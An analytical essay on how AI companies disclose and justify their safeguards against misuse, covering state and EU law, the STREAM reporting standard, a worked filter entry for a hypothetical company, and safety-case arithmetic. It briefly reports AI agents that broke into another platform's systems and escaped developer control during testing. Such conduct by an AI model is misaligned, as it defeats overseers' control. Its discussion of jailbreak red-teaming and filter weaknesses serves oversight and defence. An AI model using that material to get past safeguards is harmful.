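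The ban on false statements covers what a company publishes about catastrophic risk and its management of that risk. For large companies, it also covers claims to have followed their own frameworks. If Larch stopped testing its filter in March but wrote that it had tested it every month, the attorney general could sue. Larch would have a defence if it called the filter "robust" and honestly and reasonably believed that, even if the filter turned out to be useless. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and New York's law also gives private citizens no right to sue.

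The penalties are small for the companies involved. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the laws fully cover, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company would be $15 million.

### Consumer-protection law as a further check

American authorities can also use older laws against misleading customers that aren't specific to AI. If an attorney general gathers evidence that a company's public claim was deceptive, a court can impose penalties or order the company to change its practices. These laws do not depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

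California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure test environments. It also alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The court has yet to rule on the allegations.

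The choice of law makes sense given how narrowly SB 53 defines a critical incident. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts as one only if the model deceived its developer to evade its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The unfair-competition law lets the state challenge the assurances themselves.

Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive-practices law. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the product encouraged self-harm and violence. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents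 and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Consumer law works best on specific claims, so it is legally safer for a company to keep its claims vague. The good-faith defence in the two state laws only partly removes this incentive. A law that required companies to publish a goal and a failure rate would help, because being vague would then also break the law.

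These laws also do little about false statements in a confidential Model Report, since customers cannot rely on a claim they never see. Under the EU's system, the AI Office has to catch those statements.

### How the arrangement has worked so far

Measure 10.2 does not prescribe a format for the public summary or require a company to label it, so a reader cannot easily tell whether a system card is meant to be that summary. In practice the public relies on the system cards and frameworks that companies already publish and, in Anthropic's case, a redacted risk report. These documents often contain much more than a high-level description.

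The long documents still leave out things that a Model Report should contain. For example, Mowshowitz criticised the omission of the score needed to cross Anthropic's next biology threshold. An official at the AI Office should be able to look up that score, because a signatory has to define measurable risk tiers in the framework it gives the office. Similarly, METR used figures from Anthropic's unredacted risk report to work out how close the company was to its AI research threshold. Those figures would not help an attacker defeat a safeguard.

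The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission used the new powers within weeks. That August it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By mid-October it had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office judged insufficient, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.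 This is modest evidence for the view, because officials who found the documents insufficient had the power to demand more, which readers of a system card do not have.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

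The Model Report has a similar weakness. It is due when a model goes on the market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental versions. The Code requires companies to assess risks during development, but the AI Office may not receive a full report until the most dangerous testing is over. California's regular summaries of internal-use risk cover that period better, though in much less detail.

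California's investigation also shows why it matters that Measure 7.7 is a standing duty. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. In its November complaint, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. If the state's account is right, its legal powers obtained an important number but not the details behind it. A regulator that first asks after an incident has to fight for documents that an EU signatory must hand over at release.

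### Which details need to stay secret

A detail is worth hiding if knowing it would change what an attacker does next. Examples are a filter's exact rules and the number of flagged messages that prompts Larch's staff to review an account. An attacker who knew the number was five would stop at four. The test questions and any jailbreak that still works should also stay private.

Even these secrets lose their value over time, because users learn what triggers a filter by using the product, as Mowshowitz did with Fable 5. Hiding the rules still slows attackers and gives staff time to notice them. But if a filter would fail as soon as someone learned its rules, the company needs to improve the filter as well as keep the rules secret.

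Other details easily pass the same test. An attacker gains nothing from learning Larch's goal, the threat actor it planned for, or how many people attacked the system and for how long. Developers seem to agree, since xAI has published a numerical limit, Anthropic has described its attackers, and OpenAI has disclosed the size of one of its tests.

Whether to publish the failure rate is a harder question. If Larch publishes that it failed to close three accounts out of twenty in time, a criminal may be encouraged, but he can't learn from that figure how to avoid being shut down in time. A breakdown of the failures would be more dangerous. If it showed that all three attackers had written in Welsh, others could copy them, so Larch should fix that weakness before disclosing it. Larch should therefore publish the overall rate at release and the breakdown once it is out of date. If a company's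 overall rate is so bad that publishing it would invite attacks, the company should probably not release the model.

Some of the listed limitations and conditions for failure are safe to publish, and others would help an attacker. Publishing "Our case fails if someone publishes a universal jailbreak" is harmless, but "Our classifier cannot read text inside images" tells attackers how to get past the classifier. A company can decide line by line which statements to withhold, as the American redaction rules already require.

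The commercial argument justifies even less secrecy. A competitor could use a description of how Larch trained its classifier, but not the fact that the classifier fails 5% of the time. Larch might lose customers over that number, so a company could be tempted to call it "sensitive commercial information". Withholding it under the American term, "trade secrets", would be harder, and the duty to justify a redaction makes it harder still.

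Requiring companies to publish their failure rates would still lead some to choose easier tests or count fewer results as failures, and would reduce the candour that confidentiality encourages. The EU's system partly addresses this, because the AI Office holds the full report and could check the published figure against it. The argument for secrecy therefore justifies withholding a fairly short list of details, but not a public summary as thin as Measure 10.2 allows.

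### Whether the public can rely on the regulator

Under this arrangement the public has to trust that someone competent reads the full report. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter had doubts about that. In a statement published with it, they praised the AI Office's staff but called for the safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They warned that officials constantly faced urgent deadlines and that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They also wanted faster hiring and much higher pay, as at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from the leading companies even though it had no rules to enforce.

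They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to five to fifteen companies. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute belongs in the top category, and estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. The complaints continued into October 2026, when the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

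A regulator can also be too friendly with the companies it oversees, or reluctant to admit that it approved a bad argument. If its officials miss a flaw in a Model Report, outside biologists won't catch it because they can't read the report.

Defenders can reply that even an understaffed regulator is better placed than the public, which has no staff for this work and cannot order a recall. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported that the EU says the Act is powerful enough because companies face large fines or even bans. Companies must also keep their detailed documentation for at least ten years after release, so an official who was too busy to read it in 2026 could still use it in an investigation in 2030. More funding can also fix a shortage of staff, and New York raises it by charging developers for the office that supervises them.

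Employees can also help, since they know when a confidential report is false. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The EU chapter's lead drafters thought existing European protections were inadequate and recommended a dedicated channel for reporting to the AI Office.

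These replies show that the regulator should have the full report, but not that only the regulator should have a useful version. If the AI Office is short of biologists and security engineers, publishing the goals, test effort and failure rates would let outsiders do some of its work at no cost to the Office. The Commission could also publish whether it found each Model Report adequate while keeping the report itself secret, though the Code doesn't require it to.

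## The view that the public card should let outsiders check the claim

On this view, a company can keep some secrets, but its public card should state its goal, test and result precisely enough for a competent outsider to dispute them and find mistakes.

A careless company can call its filter "robust" as easily as a careful company can. Publishing a failure rate is riskier for the careless company, because someone might test the product and get a different figure.

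*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings from other industries. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Vioxx is the better argument for publication, because Merck had data that outsiders lacked. Volkswagen's official figures were available but false, and researchers exposed them by measuring cars on the road. In a case like Volkswagen's, a public card helps only if outsiders can also run the test.

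Outside experts do find problems when a card gives them enough information. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as the older o1. The card mentioned that each question had asked for a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer. o3 then scored 44% and o1 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). The easier version had probably hidden real progress in a dangerous skill. SecureBio's advice came out after the card, so OpenAI had not ignored it. Because OpenAI had disclosed the format, outsiders could work out why the results differed.

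Comparable reports could also let buyers reward better safeguards when weak ones would harm the buyer, as when a photo-sharing site's filter misses abusive images. Buyers have less reason to reward safeguards against biological misuse. A bank that buys a coding assistant gains little from the assistant's refusal to help a stranger make a pathogen, but it loses time whenever the filter blocks a harmless request. If every card gave both the failure rate and the false-alarm rate, some customers would choose the weaker filter. Researchers, journalists and regulators probably have to reward good misuse safeguards instead, and they can only compare companies that report the same things.

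### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

1. **Threat:** which danger the test bears on, what score would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer.
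2. **Construction and grading:** how many questions there were, what form they took, who wrote the marking rules, and who or what marked the answers.
3. **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safety mitigations that were active, and how the testers tried to get its best performance.
4. **Performance:** average or best scores, the uncertainty around them, and results under other conditions.
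5. **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or another comparison if a human one makes no sense.
6. **Interpretation:** what the company concludes, what would prove it wrong, what it expects of models in the near future, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

Asking how long staff had is useful because companies often run these tests on a tight commercial schedule. A reader should know if the safety team got the results just before the launch.

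STREAM also lets a company leave a sensitive detail out of the public report if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This is more useful to readers than a plain redaction because someone other than the company has looked at what is missing.

### What three leading reports left out

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three analysts scored the report separately. All three analysts then met to settle disagreements, and they invited each company's safety team to comment. The analysts had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard.

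At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Together, the reports partly met 16 of the 23 and fully met eight, but no single report came close to that combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory test but only 8 of 22 on another set of questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

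Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to the company's chart. The model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

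None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company printed an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what would prove its conclusion wrong. The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic used 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" of its own, and a reader cannot tell whether they tested recall or planning. Printing one question with the dangerous part blacked out would have helped a great deal, and Anthropic could have kept the other 32 secret.

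The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they had not broken any promise to follow it. But Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. Each company could improve most easily by copying what its rivals already do.

### A sample entry for a misuse safeguard

STREAM does not cover red-teaming, but most of its criteria carry over to mitigations with some changes. Testers usually want safeguards off when they measure a model's abilities, but a safeguard test should run with them on, at the settings customers get. The company describes how hard the attackers tried, rather than how testers got the model's best performance. It compares the protected model with the same model without safeguards, rather than with human experts.

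Here, the criterion on "other conditions" means testing with one safeguard switched off at a time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card does something similar for an image generator. It defines separate detection rates for the filter that reads prompts, the filter that looks at finished images, and both together. It also defines a figure for what the prompt filter catches that the image filter misses, so readers can see whether the prompt filter adds anything. The rates cover only images that OpenAI's automatic grader judged to break the rules, so they leave out harmful images that the grader missed.

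STREAM does not cover which products a safeguard protects, which customers are exempt, or how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests. It does not need to, because a model has its dangerous abilities wherever it runs, whereas a filter protects only the products on which the company has switched it on.

Here is how Larch might fill in an entry for its biology filter. Larch's account monitoring, which failed its test, would get a separate entry.

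| Item | Larch's entry | Nearest part of STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An attacker with a biology degree, a few thousand dollars, an ordinary paid account and six months gets usable answers to no more than three of our sixty questions on producing a known pathogen. | Threat |
| Coverage | The filter checks every answer in our app and programming interface, on free and paid accounts. It does not run on the version that one cloud company resells. | None |
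| Exceptions | Eleven approved research institutes use the model without the filter. Our staff review their accounts every week. | None |
| Version tested | Model 4.1 with filter 2.3, on customers' settings. We have changed neither since. | Elicitation |
| Attacker effort | Twenty biology graduates worked for forty hours each, with one paid account apiece. Two outside biologists judged which answers were usable. | Elicitation; grading |
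| Failure rate | The best attacker got three usable answers, seven got one or two, and twelve got none. With the filter off, the best attacker got nineteen. With refusal training off too, the best got fifty. | Performance; baseline |
| False alarms | The filter blocked 52 of 2,000 harmless questions from a university biology course (2.6%). | None |
| Known limits | No attacker shared jailbreaks or used several accounts. We are withholding one other limit, which a government testing institute has reviewed. | Interpretation; outside statement |
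| Date | Tested 5–16 October 2026. Entry last changed 2 November 2026. Next test due by April 2027. | None |

A critic can now ask why the resold version has no filter. A biology lecturer can see that the filter would interrupt about one question in forty. The filter cut the number of answers from nineteen to three, so Larch could not rely on refusal training if the filter failed.

A researcher could also buy an account and try to reproduce the failure rate. Larch's staff couldn't tell that researcher from an attacker and would be right to close the account. Larch therefore has to give approved researchers a way to test the filter, or outsiders won't be able to check its figure in practice.

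The entry also needs updating as attackers find new methods. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system card with a running record of the safety and security flaws that the developer has fixed. Each safety flaw would have its own ID number, as security flaws in ordinary software already do. A customer who read about a new jailbreak could then check whether Larch had fixed it.

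### What four companies disclosed about biological misuse

The August 2025 review in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* ranked Anthropic's disclosures on biological misuse first and OpenAI's second, with Google DeepMind's and xAI's well behind. But the reviewer did not think even Anthropic and OpenAI had made a complete case for their safeguards.

xAI did not explain its "filters", but it did publish a number. It reported that even without them, its model answered none of the harmful requests in its test by default and 1% of them under a jailbreak. The reviewer doubted this, because the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve gas sarin. He also allowed that xAI might have deliberately guarded against a narrower set of dangers and done that well. A line on coverage would have shown which explanation was right. Still, xAI's number was more useful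 than Google DeepMind's silence, since a critic could challenge it with a single question.

The reviewer also complained that some companies' safeguards looked adequate when switched on, but it was unclear whether they were always on. Better test results would not have answered this complaint. A reader needs the coverage and exceptions lines of Larch's entry to find out whether its safeguards are always on.

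The companies' later documents added material unevenly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared several of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, which came out in the same month as the review, reported the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations, and described the protections around the model. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on the system as a whole and covered the model's own conduct at length. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on safety evaluations and "frontier-safety considerations".

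xAI had the most catching up to do. Its document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. That was a clear advance on one unexplained word, though Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, consider Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with an extensive card.

Longer model cards did not always include more evidence about safeguards. Neither Anthropic's one-sentence list of biological protections for Fable 5.1 nor OpenAI's claim of "strongest safeguards yet" includes a failure rate.

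### What studies of disclosure have measured

*From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and 24 reports from HELM, a test suite run by Stanford researchers. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported (uncertainty range 33.5% to 42.8%), and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims were the least well supported, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% having no support.

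The sample did not include the long system cards of the leading companies, so these figures do not describe them. A small team that uploads a model in its spare time may not have the money to test it properly. Some of the unsupported claims may also be correct, because the ratings cover only whether a claim was supported. The gap between safety claims and the rest is still worrying, because readers have the fewest ways of checking safety claims themselves.

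Test results in general are hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measurement, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Most of these tests are unrelated to safeguards, but the disagreements suggest that a single company's figure for its own filter deserves some caution, even if the company is honest.

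The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average fell from 58 to 40. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition was the first to change the questions and to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers topics other than safety, such as training data and computing power, so a company could explain its safeguards fully and still score badly.

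The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies separately on sharing information. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. Every company's grade for sharing information was at least as high as its overall grade, and no overall grade was above a C+. The reviewers thus generally judged the companies better at describing their safety work than at doing it.

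Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, relying mostly on public evidence. They also had survey answers from some companies, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of the nine, including xAI, did not complete the survey. A company may therefore have lost marks for safeguards it has but did not describe. The grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out.

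Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models and put xAI among the leaders, at about 80%, alongside Microsoft and Anthropic. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for sharing information. The two studies used different evidence and assessed different things, so a single "transparency" score is of little use to someone who wants to know about safeguards. In the Atlas, risk mitigations count for just 4% of the score, so a company that left them out could still get 96 out of 100.

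### An image classifier with published error rates

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) called the card the first for a classifier of this kind.

Organisations had been choosing between such tools with little information, even though the tools work differently. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some developers train a model on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined method can miss an image if the child's face is not visible, and a website that knew this could plan for it.

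OpenAI broke its results down by age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, pointed out this gap and called on OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. If the test images resemble real ones, that signal misses nearly four in ten abusive images of Black children. Knowing this, a website can send more borderline images to human reviewers, and researchers know where the training data need work.

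Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the article, led the original proposal for model cards, which responded to this kind of gap in face-analysis software. Another co-writer, Camille François, works at ROOST, whose free review software supported the classifier from its launch. François's affiliation is a reason to discount the article's praise a little, but not its criticism, which rests on OpenAI's own numbers.

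The card also explains why a classifier can look much better in a test than in use. A classifier might catch 90% of abusive images and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, it flags 900 abusive images and 10 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags are right. If a website receives a million images, of which 100 are abusive, the same error rates mean that it flags 90 abusive images and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The same arithmetic applies to a biology filter, since very few users want to make a weapon.

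OpenAI therefore also estimated how the classifier would perform on images from real users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, and that each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. Readers can check that these figures are consistent. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of flagged images that are abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%. But the comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

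Three companies that were early users of the classifier also reported results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unidentified abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the tool caught 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children. These figures measure different things and can't be averaged, but they give other websites some idea of what to expect.

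Most outsiders cannot repeat the classifier's main test, because possessing the images is a crime almost everywhere. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent testing, and ROOST has started research into how accurate such tools are. Outsiders face a similar limit with biology filters, whose test questions also have to stay private.

Other developers of these classifiers have not published cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their tools treat Black children better or worse. OpenAI drew criticism for a gap that its competitors may share. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers", in which every developer has a reason to wait for someone else to publish. A common reporting rule would help more than praising the companies that publish, because companies could no longer avoid comparison by withholding their results.

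### Whether scoring rewards length over truth

If critics score companies on disclosure, companies may write more without testing any better. Cards are already long. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards in September 2026, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. The cards were still not easy to compare, because companies ran different tests or ran the same test with different settings.

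Automated scoring could make this worse. In the Atlas, three language models read the search results for each topic and vote on whether the coverage is "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". Scoring all 50 models costs less than $3, but the language models judge completeness and do not check whether a statement is true. A company could raise its score by having its own model write more detailed paragraphs.

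STREAM is less vulnerable because many of its criteria require a particular fact. A company can report how many questions a test had with one number, and gains nothing by adding ten more pages. Larch's whole entry would fit on a page.

A high score would not mean the test was good. Larch could meet every criterion by accurately reporting that its attackers were twenty literature students. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM rates only the reporting, not the test or the conclusions a company draws from it. The score is still useful, because a reader who learns that the attackers studied literature can dismiss the result. It becomes misleading if a journalist or a buyer treats it as a safety rating.

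Outsiders can also score a model by testing it, regardless of what its card says. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one the company developed to check whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

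But tests with common techniques are a poor measure of what a biology graduate could do in six months, and a test of refusals does not show whether staff would notice that graduate's account. Only the developer can supply the results of longer attacks, and outside tests can then show whether its figures are believable. Suppose the best of Larch's hired attackers got three usable answers in forty hours, and an outside tester using well-known tricks got ten in an afternoon. Larch would have to explain whether the filter had changed, the outsider had counted differently, or its own test had been too easy.

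## The view that the developer should argue a full case

In its entry for the biology filter, Larch reports that the best attacker got three usable answers, but it doesn't explain why three is few enough. Under this view, Larch would have to state what it believes about the remaining risk, argue for that belief in steps that a critic could dispute, and give evidence for each step.

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, under which the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for Larch's own app would therefore not cover the version that a cloud company resells without the filter.

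A list of good scores can leave out a step in the argument that the risk is low. Suppose Larch reports that its filter blocks 97% of dangerous requests, that its model refuses most of the rest, and that staff close suspicious accounts within a day. All three figures could be true and the risk still high, because one jailbreak might defeat both the filter and the refusals, and an attacker might get everything he needs in a few hours. To argue a full case, Larch would have to claim that an attacker who gets past the filter will lose his account before he has enough answers to be dangerous. A critic would then ask how many answers are enough and how quickly an attacker can get them.

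The same sentence would help Larch's own managers, who have to decide whether to release the model. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, identifies the key problem as developers having no agreed way to turn test results into decisions.

### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers build up their argument in this order:

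1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a rule for users into a requirement for its safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with our model" becomes "our safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with our model". The developer also names the threat actors and its assumptions.
2. **Set out the safeguards plan.** Some safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, as Larch's filter does. Others keep dangerous people out altogether, such as identity checks. A third group keeps the first two working, for example by fixing new jailbreaks. The plan does not cover theft of the model, so the developer has to argue that separately.
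3. **Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.** This can include red-teaming, tests on fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. **Plan regular assessment after release.** The developer keeps testing its safeguards as new jailbreaks appear, and adopts better methods as they develop.
5. **Justify that the whole is enough.** The developer explains why the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. It sends this justification to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a redacted version.

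Most system cards have some material on the second and third steps, but few have much on the fifth. The institute does not settle how much evidence is enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, and recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks.

### An example case with numbers

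*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the institute and elsewhere, shows what a complete argument might look like. It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice is defined as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. The developer claims that releasing the assistant with its safeguards adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

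Three claims support that conclusion. The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route. The safeguards and the developer's promised procedures keep the risk from that route below the limit. The safeguards will stay in place as long as the assistant is on sale.

For the second claim, the developer has to measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each attacker, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.

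Account bans would keep interrupting such a test, so the testers leave the accounts open and tell the attackers when they would have lost one. They then add the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate team has measured.

The curves feed what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The model multiplies the expected number of attempts a year by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long an attacker is willing to keep going. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up some of that time. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a month with an unprotected model, and needs *E(r)* extra months to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

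p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where *p* is the chance of success after the time in brackets. In words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer over it.

Suppose Larch makes this kind of case for its next model. Its biologists expect ten people a year to try to make a certain pathogen. Eight of them would give up after six months and two after a year, and each success would kill 1,000 people. Larch decides that its model may add no more than 25 expected deaths a year.

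With an unprotected model, an attacker would get five dangerous answers a month. Larch's red team needs six extra days for each answer. At that rate, jailbreaking would add ninety days to the time needed for fifteen answers, so they would take six months instead of three. After a year, the attacker would have got only as far as he would have in six months with an unprotected model.

| | Chance of success after six months | Chance of success after a year | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by the model |
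|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.5% | 18 | – |
| Unprotected model | 1% | 4% | 160 | 142 |
| Protected, six extra days per answer | 0.2% | 1% | 36 | 18 |
| Protected, three extra days per answer | 0.4% | 2% | 72 | 54 |

Larch can release the model, because its figure of 18 added deaths is below its limit of 25. If someone later finds a jailbreak that halves the extra time, the added deaths triple to 54 and Larch has to act.

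The table also shows how heavily the conclusion depends on a guess that nobody can check. If the biologists had guessed fifteen attempts a year instead of ten, the added deaths would have come to 27 and Larch would have failed its own test. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and at five points in their argument the only evidence they list is expert assessment. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, which seems right as long as readers see the inputs as well as the answer.

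The model also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. If the assistant inspired more people to attempt one, the estimate would be too low.

The developer in the example follows three rules. It does not release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the limit. After release, it keeps paying people to attack the safeguards and gives them money to buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a criminal might. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

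Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, but they tested whether it would be quick enough. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards worthless. Attackers still needed months to use the answers, so the yearly risk took three months to pass the limit. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and they leave that problem unsolved, so their method suits slow biological projects much better than quick cyberattacks.

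### Anthropic's case for its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in the same month as the example case, defends the stricter protections that the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic had promised to make such models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. It interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It decided against a numerical target because there are no real-world statistics for estimating the odds of an AI-assisted attack. It rejected stricter readings, such as guarding against every route, as disproportionate. Anthropic therefore both decided what the standard meant and judged whether it had met it.

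Anthropic thought the main danger was a novice who found a good universal jailbreak online and used it for weeks or months. It considered six other routes less likely: the novice might discover a jailbreak independently, buy one, abuse an exemption for trusted users, piece an answer together from harmless-looking questions, steal the model's weights, or use a copy that somebody else had stolen.

Anthropic's best evidence was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got through all eight, and they needed about fifty hours on average. But the challenge tested earlier filters. The ones Anthropic planned to release were smaller and aimed to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to beat. In an automated test on attacks from an earlier bug bounty, the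 new system blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. That is encouraging, but attackers would also try new methods, which this test did not cover.

Another experiment tested whether a successful jailbreak would help much. Twenty-four people with scientific training but no biology experience had up to sixteen hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. The eight who used a protected model with a working jailbreak did no better than the eight who had only the internet. The eight with an unprotected model did significantly better than both. The groups were small, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak would damage answers as badly as this one.

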